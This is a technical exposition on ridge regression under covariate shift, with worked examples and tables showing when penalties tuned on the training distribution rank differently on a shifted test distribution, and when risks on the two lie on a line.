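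Another sufficient condition is that β* lies in P's subspace. Then w = 0, so the training data determine every nonzero coefficient, and E_Q is a multiple of t². This condition does not restrict Q.

The remaining condition concerns averages over many tasks. If β* is random, with uncorrelated coefficients of mean square 1, then X averages to zero and the average risk on Q is a linear function of the average risk on P. In the hospital example, with drug effects of +0.8 and −0.8 equally likely, the average of R_Q is 0.5t² + 0.32, which is linear in R_P. The risks for either task alone do not lie on that line. LeJeune and colleagues note that in high dimensions a single task behaves like the average, and they base their theorem for high-dimensional models on this.

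When X = 0, the line's slope is vᵀΣ_Q v / ‖v‖², the factor by which the shift changes the variance of the learnable part of the signal. Its intercept, measured in excess risk, is the error from unseen directions.

LeJeune and colleagues found evidence that real features behave this way in YOLOv5, a neural network that finds objects in images and computes 512 features along the way. On each of two image collections, COCO 2017 and VOC 2012, 100 directions accounted for about 96% of the variance of those features. The two 100-dimensional subspaces had a similarity of 0.855, where 1 means identical. They also found that the squared errors of about a dozen detectors on the two collections lay close to a line, and they suggest that the overlap between the subspaces helps explain this.

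The theorem supports that explanation only loosely. The similarity is the square root of an average squared cosine, so a typical direction in one subspace has about 27% of its squared length outside the other, and neither subspace contains the other. The detectors also have different architectures and features, whereas the theorem compares one model at different penalties.

### Directions with little training variance

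Real inputs rarely have exactly zero variance in any direction. If the first hospital's doses vary a little, unlimited data reveal both coefficients, and ridge regression with λ = 0 returns β* exactly. Zero penalty is then the best choice on both distributions. The rest of the path can still be badly out of order. With a dose variance of 0.01 on P and everything else as in the worked example, a developer who tries three common penalties gets:

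| λ | E_P | E_Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.202 |
| 1 | 0.256 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 0.833 | 0.006 |

The order on Q is the exact reverse of the order on P. At these penalties, ridge regression shrinks the dose coefficient by at least 91%, so the dose is effectively unseen. In general, a direction is effectively unseen when its variance on P is small compared with λ. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) contains a similar warning about penalties tuned on P when Q concentrates in directions that P covers weakly.

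With unlimited data, a much smaller penalty fixes this. For example, λ = 0.001 reduces E_Q to 0.003. With a finite training set, a very small penalty lets label noise distort the fit in those same weakly covered directions.

### The same effect without a penalty

The cross term can also reverse a ranking when there is no penalty to tune. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) study the effect of adding correctly labelled training points in noiseless linear regression with fewer points than coefficients. Among the models that fit every point, they use the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

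In their example the original training set has one point, (0, 0, 1), which determines only the third coefficient. The extra point is (1, 1, 0), which determines the sum of the other two. Suppose the first true coefficient is 1 and the second is 0. Without the extra point the model sets both to 0, an error of 1 in the first coefficient only. With it, the model splits the sum equally and sets both to 0.5, an error of 0.5 in each. If the first input has variance 1 and the second has variance 4, the excess risk rises from 1 to 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.25, even though the extra point gave the model correct information.

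Their general formula for the difference in risk contains the same kind of product, here of the error that the extra data remove and the error that remains. Extra data are guaranteed to do no harm if the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances, if the combined data span every direction, or if only one point is added and it is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix. These conditions resemble those for the ridge path.

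### Denoising

LeJeune and colleagues prove a related result for recovering a signal x from a noisy measurement y = x + z. The signals lie in a d_P-dimensional subspace on P and a different d_Q-dimensional subspace on Q, and the noise variances are σ_P² and σ_Q². This is not strictly a covariate shift, because the model predicts the signal from the measurement, and changing the distribution of signals also changes which signal is likely given a measurement.

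The ridge-penalised linear denoiser projects the measurement onto P's subspace and multiplies the result by α = 1/(1 + σ_P² + λ). Its squared errors per signal dimension are

R_P = (1 − α)² + α²σ_P²

R_Q = aR_P + (1 − a) + α²((d_P/d_Q)σ_Q² − aσ_P²)

The overlap a is the share of the variance of Q's signals that falls inside P's subspace. With a = 0.5, equal dimensions and noise variance 1 on both sides, the risks are:

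| λ | α | R_P | R_Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.556 | 0.833 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 0.680 | 0.860 |

The unpenalised denoiser is best on P, but λ = 1 is best on Q. The projection passes on the same amount of noise under both distributions but only half of Q's signal, so scaling the output down further lowers the risk on Q. This effect involves no cross term. For equal dimensions and equal noise variance σ², the penalty that minimises R_Q is σ²(1 − a)/a, which is positive whenever the overlap is incomplete.

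The last term of R_Q makes the relation nonlinear. Since α is below 1, the term's absolute value is at most |(d_P/d_Q)σ_Q² − aσ_P²|, so it tends to zero as both noise variances do. With noise variance 0.01 in the example above, the term is at most 0.005, while R_Q ranges from 0.51 to 1 along the path. The best penalty for Q is still not zero, but it improves R_Q by only 0.00005, compared with 0.042 when the noise variance is 1. The relation is exactly linear at any noise level if (d_P/d_Q)σ_Q² = aσ_P².

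These formulas assume that the denoiser is fitted to P itself. For linear denoisers fitted to finite training sets, *Double Descent and Overfitting under Noisy Inputs and Distribution Shift* (2023) gives separate bounds for test signals inside and outside the training subspace. Inside the subspace, the error under shift depends mainly on how much the means and covariances of the two distributions differ.

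LeJeune and colleagues extend their formula to compressed sensing, in which a random matrix first reduces the signal to n measurements. The relation between R_P and R_Q then holds up to an error proportional to ε, with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. For two ten-dimensional subspaces, ε = 0.05 and a probability of 99%, their bound requires about 36,000 measurements.

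## How does noise in a finite training set pull the best ridge penalties apart?

With unlimited data and shared directions, a smaller penalty is better on both distributions. With a finite training set, the best penalty depends on a tradeoff between removing label noise and shrinking signal. This tradeoff differs between directions, and a shift in the inputs changes how much each direction contributes to the risk, so the best penalty can differ between the two distributions.

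### The best penalty for a single direction

Suppose again that Σ_P and Σ_Q have the same eigenvectors, with variances s_i on P and q_i on Q. Suppose also that the n training inputs have exactly the covariance matrix Σ_P, which is nearly true when there are many more examples than inputs. Ordinary least squares then estimates the coefficient along direction i as β_i* plus noise of variance σ²/(ns_i), and ridge regression multiplies that estimate by s_i/(s_i + λ). The mean squared error of the resulting coefficient is

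V_i(λ) = (λ²β_i*² + s_iσ²/n) / (s_i + λ)²

The first term in the numerator comes from shrinkage and the second from noise. The excess risks weight these errors by the variances:

E_P = Σ_i s_i V_i(λ)

E_Q = Σ_i q_i V_i(λ)

Both are averages over the label noise, so they rank penalties by their performance on a typical training set, and a single fitted model can do better or worse.

The slope of V_i is

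dV_i/dλ = 2s_i(λβ_i*² − σ²/n) / (s_i + λ)³

so V_i falls until λ reaches

λ_i = σ²/(nβ_i*²)

and rises afterwards. The variance s_i does not appear in λ_i. A direction with little training variance has a noisier estimate and needs more shrinkage, but the same λ already shrinks it more, and the two effects cancel exactly. Only the strength of the signal matters. If σ²/n = 0.1, a coefficient of 1 needs a penalty of 0.1, a coefficient of 0.2 needs 2.5, and a coefficient of zero needs an infinite one.

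### The reversal interval

Ridge regression uses a single λ for every direction, so the best penalty is a compromise. *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (Timmermans and Alvarez, 2026) derives the equation for the best compromise on P when the training inputs are fixed. In the notation used here, λ_P equals σ²/n divided by a weighted average of the squared coefficients, with weights s_i²/(s_i + λ_P)³. For Q, the same derivation gives weights s_iq_i/(s_i + λ_Q)³. If Q moves variance towards directions with weak signal, the weighted average is lower for Q than for P, so λ_Q is higher than λ_P.

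Take two inputs with Σ_P = I, Σ_Q = diag(0.1, 1.9), β* = (1, 0.2) and σ²/n = 0.1, as with 100 training examples and noise variance 10. Because the training variances are equal, each squared coefficient is weighted by its input's variance on P or Q. The weighted average is 0.52 on P and 0.088 on Q, so the best penalties are 0.1/0.52 = 0.19 and 0.1/0.088 = 1.14.

| λ | E_P | E_Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
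| 0.2 | 0.168 | 0.144 |
| 0.5 | 0.204 | 0.108 |
| 1 | 0.310 | 0.094 |
| 4 | 0.674 | 0.121 |
| infinite | 1.040 | 0.176 |

The second input has most of the variance on Q, but its coefficient is too small to estimate well. Least squares estimates it with a mean squared error of 0.1, while setting it to zero gives an error of 0.04. Heavy shrinkage therefore does little harm on Q. It does more harm on P because it also distorts the estimate of the first coefficient, and errors in that coefficient matter ten times as much on P as on Q.

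Between 0.19 and 1.14, E_P rises with λ while E_Q falls, so any two penalties in this interval rank in opposite orders on P and Q. Reducing λ from 1 to 0.2 cuts E_P from 0.310 to 0.168 and raises E_Q from 0.094 to 0.144. Two penalties that both lie below the interval, or both above it, keep their order. If only one lies inside, the order may or may not change. For example, 0 and 0.2 keep their order, but 0 and 1 swap. Picking the best penalty on P gives an excess risk on Q 55% above the lowest possible.

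For shared directions, both best penalties must lie between the smallest and the largest λ_i, because every V_i decreases with the penalty below that range and increases with it above. If Q has all its variance in one direction, its best penalty is that direction's λ_i. In the example, the best penalty for Q could therefore be anything from 0.1 to 2.5, depending on the shift.

The interval shrinks as n grows, because every λ_i is proportional to 1/n. With ten times as many examples, it runs from 0.019 to 0.114, and the best penalty for P does 8% worse on Q than the best penalty for Q, instead of 55% worse.

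If the two coefficients are equal, the interval disappears. With β* = (1, 1) and everything else unchanged, V_1 and V_2 are the same function, and since Σ_P and Σ_Q have the same total variance, the curves for E_P and E_Q coincide.

### Curves with two minima

The interval argument assumes that each risk curve has a single minimum. This is guaranteed when all the training variances are equal, as above, but not in general. Timmermans and Alvarez show a case with several critical points. In simulations with 20 to 500 examples and up to twice as many features, they also searched for better penalties than the one their procedure returned. In isolated cases the best penalty was very different from the returned one, but the errors never differed by more than one part in 10,000.

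Extra minima therefore do little harm on P, but they can matter a great deal on Q. Let Σ_P = diag(1, 0.01), β* = (0.1, 1) and σ²/n = 0.01. The penalties 0.011 and 0.92 tie for the lowest E_P, at 0.0148, while λ = 0.1, between them, gives 0.0167. If the shift swaps the variances of the two inputs, E_Q is 0.50 at the smaller penalty and 0.98, about twice as high, at the larger one.

### The same best penalty with a different order

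P and Q can have the same best penalty but different rankings of the other penalties on the path. In the earlier example with Σ_P = diag(1, 0.1), Σ_Q = diag(0.1, 1) and β* = (1, 1), adding noise with σ²/n = 0.1 gives λ_1 = λ_2 = 0.1, because both coefficients equal 1. Every weighting of the two directions therefore gives the lowest risk at a penalty of 0.1.

| λ | E_P | E_Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 1.010 |
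| 0.1 | 0.141 | 0.509 |
| 1 | 0.358 | 0.862 |

Using no penalty (λ = 0) beats λ = 1 on P but loses to it on Q. A penalty of 0 lets in too much noise and a penalty of 1 shrinks too much, and the two distributions weight these errors differently. Noise does the most damage to the second coefficient, which matters most on Q. On any Q with these shared directions, two penalties can swap order only if they lie on opposite sides of 0.1.

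Under such a shift, the same penalty is best both in and out of distribution, so a developer who searches a fine grid of penalties loses nothing, but one who compares two poorly chosen penalties may pick the one that does worse out of distribution.

### Random coefficients

Real coefficients are rarely all equal, but they can be equally strong on average. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, assume that each feature has a small, independent random effect on the outcome. Write p for the number of features, φ for the ratio p/n, and α² for the expected sum of squared coefficients. As n and p grow together, the risk of ridge regression on P approaches a limit that is lowest at

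λ* = φσ²/α²

This is the formula for a single direction with β_i*² replaced by its average, α²/p. With 100 features, 200 examples and equal signal and noise (α² = σ²), the best penalty is 0.5. The formula holds for any feature covariance matrix.

Patil and colleagues show that λ* is also best on every shifted distribution, and that this holds exactly in finite samples. Let Σ̂ be the covariance matrix of the training sample. Averaged over the random coefficients and the noise, the slope of E_Q is

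dE_Q/dλ = 2(λα²/p − σ²/n) · tr[(Σ̂ + λI)⁻³ Σ̂ Σ_Q]

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is never negative, whatever Σ_Q is, so the shift affects how steep the curve is but not where it turns. The argument does not require shared directions.

There is also a Bayesian reason. If the coefficients are normally distributed, ridge regression with λ* returns their posterior mean, which minimises the expected value of (β − β*)ᵀΣ(β − β*) for every Σ. In this setting, a developer can tune the penalty by cross-validation on P without knowing the shift.

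Dobriban and Wager acknowledge that the assumption is strong, but defend it with cases in which dense ridge models do well, such as classifying documents by the counts of thousands of different words. Patil and colleagues consider random isotropic coefficients generally unrealistic, although they cite later work that extends the formula for P to most fixed coefficient vectors in the unit ball. The danger is a shift that favours directions with unusually large or small coefficients, which relates the shift to the task (γ ≠ κ in the high-dimensional theory).

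Dobriban and Wager also found a reversal between training distributions. They prove that when p = n, the noise variance is 1 and the best penalty is used, the risk R_P times the expected squared error of the coefficients equals α² in the limit. That squared error is the excess risk on a Q with Σ_Q = I. Suppose two hospitals have different mixes of patients but the same true coefficients, with α² = 4, and each has as many patients as features. If the models tuned at the two hospitals have risks of 1.6 and 2 on their own patients, their excess risks on this Q are 2.5 and 2, so the model with the lower risk at its own hospital does worse on Q.

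### As many features as examples

When p is comparable to n, the sample covariance matrix is no longer close to Σ_P, and the formula for V_i fails. Patil and colleagues derive the limit of the risk on Q for this case. They let n and p grow with p/n → φ, and assume that the inputs have some variance in every direction on P. For a covariate shift, their result is

R_Q = B_Q + ṽ(σ² + B_P) + σ²

B_P = μ² β*ᵀ(Σ_P + μI)⁻¹ Σ_P (Σ_P + μI)⁻¹β*

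B_Q is the same expression with Σ_Q in the middle. These are the shrinkage errors for unlimited data from the previous section, with an effective penalty μ in place of λ. The effective penalty solves

μ = λ + (μ/n) tr[Σ_P(Σ_P + μI)⁻¹]

and is larger than λ whenever λ is positive, because a small sample shrinks the coefficients by itself. The remaining quantity,

ṽ = (1/n) tr[Σ_QΣ_P(Σ_P + μI)⁻²] / (1 − (1/n) tr[Σ_P²(Σ_P + μI)⁻²])

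says how strongly noise in the training labels feeds into predictions on Q. It multiplies σ² + B_P, because the part of the signal that the model fails to fit in training acts as additional noise. When φ is close to zero, μ approaches λ and the formula reduces to the sum over directions used above.

The effect is easiest to see with isotropic training inputs (Σ_P = I) and more features than examples. With no explicit penalty, the equation for μ gives μ = φ − 1. At φ = 1.5, the smallest-norm model that interpolates the training data is therefore shrunk as if by a penalty of 0.5. It recovers on average two thirds of each coefficient, because the training inputs span only two thirds of the dimensions and the model has no component in the others.

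### Negative penalties

If the built-in shrinkage is too strong, a negative λ can offset it. The fit then minimises the squared error minus a multiple of the sum of squared coefficients, which favours larger coefficients. For p > n, the solution still exists as long as λ stays above the negative of the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix. In the isotropic example with φ = 1.5, this limit is about −0.05, and lowering λ from 0 to the limit reduces the effective penalty from 0.5 to 0.22. A negative λ also makes the fit more sensitive to noise.

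Patil and colleagues work out when the best penalty is negative. Their main results, for coefficients that do not change between P and Q, are:

| Features and examples | Inputs and coefficients | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Any ratio | Any Σ_P and Σ_Q, random coefficients of equal average strength | Positive |
| p < n | Any Σ_P and Σ_Q, any β* | Not negative |
| p > n | Σ_P = Σ_Q = I | Positive |
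| p > n | Any Σ_P, Σ_Q = I | Not negative |
| p > n | Σ_P = I, signal aligned with high variance on Q | Negative |
| p > n | Σ_P = Σ_Q, signal well aligned with high variance | Negative |

With fewer features than examples, least squares has no shrinkage for a negative penalty to undo, so a negative penalty would add both bias and noise on any Q. The theorem does not cover the earlier hospital example, where a negative penalty was best, because the dose did not vary in training.

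For isotropic training inputs the alignment condition is

β*ᵀΣ_Qβ* > v̄_Q (‖β*‖² + (φ/(φ − 1))³ σ²)

where v̄_Q is the average variance of the inputs on Q. The left side is the variance of the signal on Q, and v̄_Q‖β*‖² is what that variance would be if Q spread its variance evenly over all directions. The signal therefore has to lie where Q has more variance than average, by enough to outweigh the noise term. Without a shift, Σ_Q = I and the two sides differ only by the noise term, so the condition fails. A penalty that has to be positive on P can thus have to be negative on Q.

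The noise term is large when p is just above n. Its multiplier is 1,331 at φ = 1.1, 27 at φ = 1.5, and 1.4 at φ = 10.

In one of their numerical illustrations, the training inputs are isotropic, φ is 1.5 and σ² is 0.01. On Q, neighbouring features have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step, so the variance ranges from about 1/3 in one direction to 3 in another. The coefficient vector is half the sum of the unit vectors in those two directions. By the risk formula, the best penalty is 0.03 on P and about −0.004 on Q. The change of sign makes little difference here, since using 0.03 on Q raises the excess risk only from 0.224 to 0.229.

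The gap widens if the whole signal lies along the direction with variance 3. With a coefficient vector of length 1 the formula gives:

| λ | Effective penalty μ | E_P | E_Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03 | 0.39 | 0.384 | 0.544 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.353 | 0.576 |
| 0.015 | 0.54 | 0.352 | 0.599 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.368 | 0.727 |

Risk on P is lowest at λ = 0.015 and risk on Q is lowest near λ = −0.03, so the first three rows rank in opposite orders on P and Q. The interpolating model, with λ = 0, has almost the same risk on P as the model that is best on P, and clearly lower risk on Q. Patil and colleagues suggest that such shifts may help explain why interpolating models do well in practice.

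Software that accepts only positive penalties cannot find the best penalty for this Q. Averaging many unpenalised models, each trained on a random part of the data, would not help either. Patil and colleagues prove that such averages reproduce ridge regression only with additional shrinkage. The averages are enough to reach the lowest risk when p < n, but not always when p > n.

### A test on handwritten digits

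Patil and colleagues also looked for the effect in MNIST images. They turned each image into 1,000 random features, fitted ridge regression to 64 images to predict the digit's value, and averaged the results over 100 training samples. To create a shift, they removed more and more digits from the test set.

| Digits removed from the test set | Best penalty |
|---|---|
| None | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.48 |
| 3, 4 | 0.00 |
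| 2, 3, 4 | −0.48 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.44 |

The best penalty fell steadily and became negative, but at the strongest shift, when the ones were removed as well, it jumped above its starting value. Patil and colleagues suggest that removing the ones reduces the alignment between signal and covariance.

This may not test the theorem on covariate shift, because removing digits selects test images by their label. If an image determines its digit, this is still a covariate shift, but the digit's relation to the random features is unlikely to be exactly linear, so the best linear predictor may change with the mix of digits. The theory for changed coefficients could then apply instead, and under that theory a negative penalty can be best even when p < n.

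### Does more data help on both distributions?

With a fixed penalty, more training data can raise the risk even without a shift, as Patil and colleagues prove for isotropic inputs. For a fixed λ, the part of the risk due to noise rises with φ = p/n until φ = 1 + λ and then falls, while the part due to shrinkage always rises with φ. If the noise is strong enough, increasing n from a small value towards p makes predictions worse. With σ² = ‖β*‖² = 1 and λ = 0.01, doubling the number of examples from p/2 to p raises the excess risk from 1.46 to 4.57.

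Tuning the penalty removes the problem. In the same example, the best penalty for each sample size gives an excess risk of 0.78 with p/2 examples and 0.62 with p examples. Patil and colleagues prove that the lowest risk on Q along the ridge path, including negative penalties, never rises as φ falls, for any covariate shift and even if the coefficients change too.

The guarantee requires a penalty tuned for Q. A penalty tuned on P can make additional data harmful on Q. Return to the example with β* = (1, 0.2) and Σ_Q = diag(0.1, 1.9), raise the noise variance to 100, and compare training sets of 25 and 100 examples:

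| Training examples | E_P, tuned on P | E_Q, tuned on P | E_Q, tuned on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.920 | 0.244 | 0.172 |
| 100 | 0.684 | 0.310 | 0.162 |

With more data, the best penalty on P falls from 7.7 to 1.9. The smaller penalty suits the strong first coefficient but lets more noise into the estimate of the weak second one, which matters most on Q. The model trained on more data does better on P and worse on Q, even though both developers chose the best penalty for P.

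### Pooling, pre-training and kernels

*Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Ramchandran and Mukherjee, 2026) extends these results to training data from several sources, such as hospitals, that have different average inputs but the same coefficients. It compares fitting one ridge model to all the data with averaging separate models, one for each source. When the coefficients are random with equal average strength, the single tuned model always has the lower risk on a test distribution unlike any of the sources.

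Pooled ridge regression with λ* has the lowest average error of all estimators that are linear in the outcomes, for any Σ_Q. This is why λ* is the best penalty, and it also means that no average of ridge models can have lower average error, because such an average is linear in the outcomes. For one fixed coefficient vector, Ramchandran and Mukherjee give formulas for both risks but do not identify which optimally weighted average is best in general, because the best weights depend on how the coefficients relate to the differences between sources.

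Without a penalty, averaging separately trained models can work better than training one model on the pooled data. If two hospitals have 50 patients each and the model has 100 features, the pooled data set has exactly as many examples as features, which is where noise has its greatest effect. Each separate model is trained on half as many examples as features, which shrinks its coefficients and makes it more stable.

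Hedges (2025), in *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal*, finds a similar gap for models trained on one task and then fine-tuned on another, with a penalty on the distance from the first model's coefficients. Hedges shows that the first-step penalty that is best for the first task is almost never the best for the second.

The direction of the gap depends on ρ, the inner product of the two tasks' coefficient vectors divided by the squared length of the first. The second task benefits from a larger first-step penalty than the first task does when ρ is between 0 and 1, and from a smaller one when ρ is above 1. With unlimited data and isotropic inputs, the ideal starting point for the second task is ρ times the first task's coefficients. For ρ = 0.8, reaching that point requires a first-step penalty of 0.25, although the best penalty for the first task is zero. In experiments with neural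 networks on image and text classification, Hedges found that stronger regularisation in the first step helped the second task in every domain.

This is a shift in the task, because the coefficients change. A pure covariate shift has ρ = 1, the boundary between the two cases, so any gap must come from the covariance matrices. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) analyses the same two-step procedure for tasks that may also differ in their covariance matrices and noise levels.

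For kernel ridge regression, Della Vecchia and colleagues report that the ordinary estimator, fitted to P without correcting for the shift, still reaches the best possible rate of convergence on Q if the density ratio q/p is bounded or has a bounded second moment. This requires a suitable penalty, and minimizing the risk on P may not find one. In such problems the ridge path contains a good predictor for Q, and the loss in performance comes from choosing the wrong λ. If the true function lies outside the model class, the uncorrected estimator may not converge to the best available predictor for Q, however well the developer chooses λ.

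## Why do many high-dimensional regression models fall on a single line?

The reversals so far involved errors in a few directions, with one model's errors where Q had little variance and the other's where Q had a lot. A model with hundreds of features has errors in hundreds of directions, so its risks on P and Q are averages over many directions. For several common training methods, one average is a linear function of the other.

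Suppose P gives every feature variance 1, while Q gives half of the features variance 0.1 and the other half 1.9, and a model's coefficient errors are independent normal noise with the same variance for every feature. The ratio of excess risks, E_Q/E_P, is an average of Q's variances, weighted by the squared errors. With two features it can be anywhere between 0.1 and 1.9. Its mean is 1 for any number of features p, but its standard deviation is 0.9·√(2/(p + 2)), which is 0.64 for two features, 0.27 for 20 and 0.045 for 800. So with 800 features, almost every such model has about the same excess risk on Q as on P.

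Ordinary least squares makes only this kind of error. For Gaussian inputs and more than p + 1 training examples, Tripuraneni and colleagues give its excess risk, averaged over training sets:

E_P = σ²p / (n − p − 1)

E_Q = σ² tr(Σ_QΣ_P⁻¹) / (n − p − 1)

Dividing one by the other cancels n and σ². Least-squares models trained on different amounts of data, or on noisier or cleaner labels, therefore fall, on average, on one line through the origin. Its slope is the ratio of variance on Q to variance on P, averaged over the eigenvectors of Σ_P. The extreme ratios c and C, which determine the guarantee for arbitrary predictors, no longer matter.

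Ridge regression also shrinks the coefficients, and the error from shrinking depends on β*. Penalised models fall on the same line as unpenalised ones only if the shift affects both kinds of error in the same way.

### A scaled truth plus noise

LeJeune and colleagues study this in the proportional regime, where n and p grow in a fixed ratio. As in their model with unlimited data, P has variance 1 in every direction of a subspace and none outside it, and v is the part of β* inside that subspace.

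A trained model then behaves like

β̂ = av + noise

where a is a single number and the noise is independent and normal, with the same variance in every direction of the subspace. "Behaves like" has a precise meaning here: as p grows, the risks of the trained model converge to the risks of this random vector. The loss, the penalty, the labels and the sample size affect the outcome only through a and the noise level.

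Write N for the total squared length of the noise. The excess risk on P is

E_P = (1 − a)²‖v‖² + N

The first term is the error from shrinking the signal, and N is the error from noise. As in the previous section's ridge formula, N comes from both label noise and unfitted signal.

To write the excess risk on Q, LeJeune and colleagues need three numbers:

- γ is the variance of the learnable signal xᵀv on Q, divided by its variance on P.
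- κ is the average variance of the inputs on Q over the directions that P covers. Each of those directions has variance 1 on P, so κ is also the factor by which the shift multiplies the error from noise.
- μ is the variance of the whole signal xᵀβ* on Q, divided by the variance of its learnable part there. It is at least 1, and it equals 1 when Q has no signal in directions that P leaves out. (The letter stood for the effective penalty above. That penalty is m from here on.)

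If Σ_P and Σ_Q have the same eigenvectors, then

E_Q = γ(1 − a)²‖v‖² + κN + γ(μ − 1)‖v‖²

The last term is the floor from unseen directions, which is the same for every candidate.

### When the line exists

If γ = κ, the first two terms of E_Q add up to γE_P, which leaves

E_Q = γE_P + γ(μ − 1)‖v‖²

This is a line with slope γ and a floor that μ determines. LeJeune and colleagues prove that with squared error a monotonic relation holds across all the models their theorem covers if and only if γ = κ, and that it is then this line. They call such a shift task-independent. The theorem makes these assumptions:

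- n and p grow in a fixed ratio.
- The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero on both distributions.
- Σ_P is isotropic on its subspace, meaning that it has the same variance in every direction there, and the subspace takes up a fixed share of the p dimensions.
- Σ_P and Σ_Q have the same eigenvectors.
- The coefficients in β* are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero and light tails.
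- Each training label depends on the input only through xᵀβ* and independent noise, and the average squared label is finite.
- Training minimises a convex loss, subject to a mild limit on how fast the loss grows, plus a ridge penalty with λ > 0.
- γ, κ and μ converge as p grows.

The family includes models trained with different penalties, amounts of data, noise levels and even losses, such as the logistic loss on yes-or-no labels. Any two models in the family with equal excess risk on P also have equal excess risk on Q, even if they were trained very differently.

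The proof has three steps. The scaled-truth form comes first, because it reduces every model to a few numbers. The risks are then linear in a, a² and N:

E_P = ‖v‖² − 2a‖v‖² + a²‖v‖² + N

E_Q = γμ‖v‖² − 2aγ‖v‖² + a²γ‖v‖² + κN

Because of this linearity, if E_Q is an increasing function of E_P for every choice of a and N, that function must be a straight line, and γ must equal κ. When N grows slightly while a stays fixed, E_P rises by the same amount and E_Q by κ times as much, so the function has slope κ at every point. When a changes while N stays fixed, E_Q changes by γ times as much as E_P, so the slope must also be γ.

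When γ and κ differ, models that err only by shrinking, such as a ridge path with unlimited data, lie on a line with slope γ. Models that err only through noise, such as least squares, lie on a line with slope κ. A family that mixes the two errors in varying proportions spreads out between these lines. The theorem's "only if" therefore applies to its whole family of models, and a narrower family can keep its ranking under a task-dependent shift.

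### The condition on the earlier example

The previous section had a ridge example with β* = (1, 0.2), Σ_P = I and Σ_Q = diag(0.1, 1.9). Here

γ = (0.1 × 1 + 1.9 × 0.04) / 1.04 ≈ 0.17

κ = (0.1 + 1.9) / 2 = 1

The shift cuts the error from shrinking to about a sixth and leaves the error from noise unchanged. Penalties of zero and 0.48 both give an excess risk of 0.200 on P. At zero, all of it comes from noise, so E_Q is also 0.200. At 0.48, 0.108 comes from shrinking and 0.092 from noise, so E_Q is about 0.17 × 0.108 + 0.092 = 0.110. With many more examples than features and isotropic training inputs, the best penalty for Q is κ/γ times the best for P. Here κ/γ is 5.9 and the best penalty for P is 0.19, so the best for Q is about 1.14, as found earlier.

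We can see the same effect in high dimensions by copying each feature 400 times and rescaling β* to length 1, with 1,000 training examples and noise variance 0.2. The formula of Patil and colleagues gives the two parts of the error for ridge regression. The last two columns have κ = 1, and γ = 1.83 is the case in which the large coefficients are on the features with variance 1.9 under Q, instead of those with variance 0.1.

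| λ | Error from shrinking | Error from noise | E_P | E_Q, γ = 0.17 | E_Q, γ = 1.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.16 | 0.076 | 0.200 | 0.276 | 0.213 | 0.339 |
| 1.5 | 0.450 | 0.062 | 0.512 | 0.138 | 0.885 |

If the coefficients were unrelated to Q's variances, γ would be 1 and E_Q would equal E_P in every row. A penalty of 1.5 does better on Q than 0.16, the best penalty on P, when γ = 0.17, but it does worse on Q than no penalty when γ = 1.83.

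Even under a task-dependent shift, some rankings are guaranteed to hold. Apart from the floor, E_Q always lies between γE_P and κE_P. A model therefore has lower risk than its rival on Q if its excess risk on P is less than γ/κ times the rival's, or κ/γ times if κ is smaller. Here the threshold is 17%. The guarantee for arbitrary linear predictors, with variance ratios of 0.1 and 1.9, would require less than about 5%.

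### The line in a simulation

LeJeune and colleagues tested the theorem with 1,000 training examples and 800 features. P's inputs filled 720 of the 800 dimensions. Q's filled 640, of which 560 were shared with P, and Q had variance 2 in each of them. This gives γ = κ ≈ 1.56 and μ ≈ 1.14, so the predicted line is

E_Q = 1.56E_P + 0.20

The 0.20 is the signal in the 80 dimensions that never appear in data from P. Each trial consisted of drawing one random data set with noise variance 0.2 and fitting ridge regression with different penalties.

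The points lay close to the predicted line. As the penalty rises from zero, both risks fall until the penalty reaches its best value, and then both rise again. In the high-dimensional limit, the curve would return along the same line. With 800 features it can deviate slightly, and LeJeune and colleagues note that individual models can have locally non-monotonic relationships. The ranking may reverse only for pairs of models with similar risk on P, which can include models with penalties on either side of the best one.

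### Training inputs with unequal variances

Real features rarely have the same variance in every direction. LeJeune and colleagues also prove a version for arbitrary covariance matrices and a fixed β*. If direction i has training variance s_i, the coefficient there behaves like

β̂_i = (a s_i β_i* + √(c s_i) g_i) / (s_i + b)

where g_i is a standard normal variable, and a, b and c are the same for every direction. The new number b acts as an effective penalty. It shrinks low-variance directions more than high-variance ones, so a change in b alters how the error spreads across directions. A single relation must now hold for every b as well.

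The general condition concerns three functions of b. On P they are

Γ_P(b) = β*ᵀΣ_P²(Σ_P + bI)⁻¹β*

Λ_P(b) = β*ᵀΣ_P³(Σ_P + bI)⁻²β*

Θ_P(b) = tr[Σ_P²(Σ_P + bI)⁻²]

each divided by p. The first two measure the signal that the model picks up and the third measures the noise. The versions for Q replace one factor of Σ_P by Σ_Q. A monotonic relation exists if and only if one positive number ρ satisfies Γ_Q = ρΓ_P, Λ_Q = ρΛ_P and Θ_Q = ρΘ_P for every b > 0. It is then a line with slope ρ.

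The condition is easier to interpret when the two matrices share their eigenvectors and the training variance s takes finitely many values across directions. The functions s/(s + b) for different values of s are linearly independent, so the condition must hold separately in each group of directions with the same s. In every group with s > 0, Q's variance must average ρs, both unweighted and weighted by the squared coefficients.

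This is a weaker version of the rule that Σ_Q = kΣ_P preserves every comparison between linear predictors. In high dimensions, the proportionality only has to hold on average over each group of directions, rather than in every direction. If P is isotropic, all the directions it covers form one group, and the only remaining condition is that the plain and weighted averages agree, which is γ = κ.

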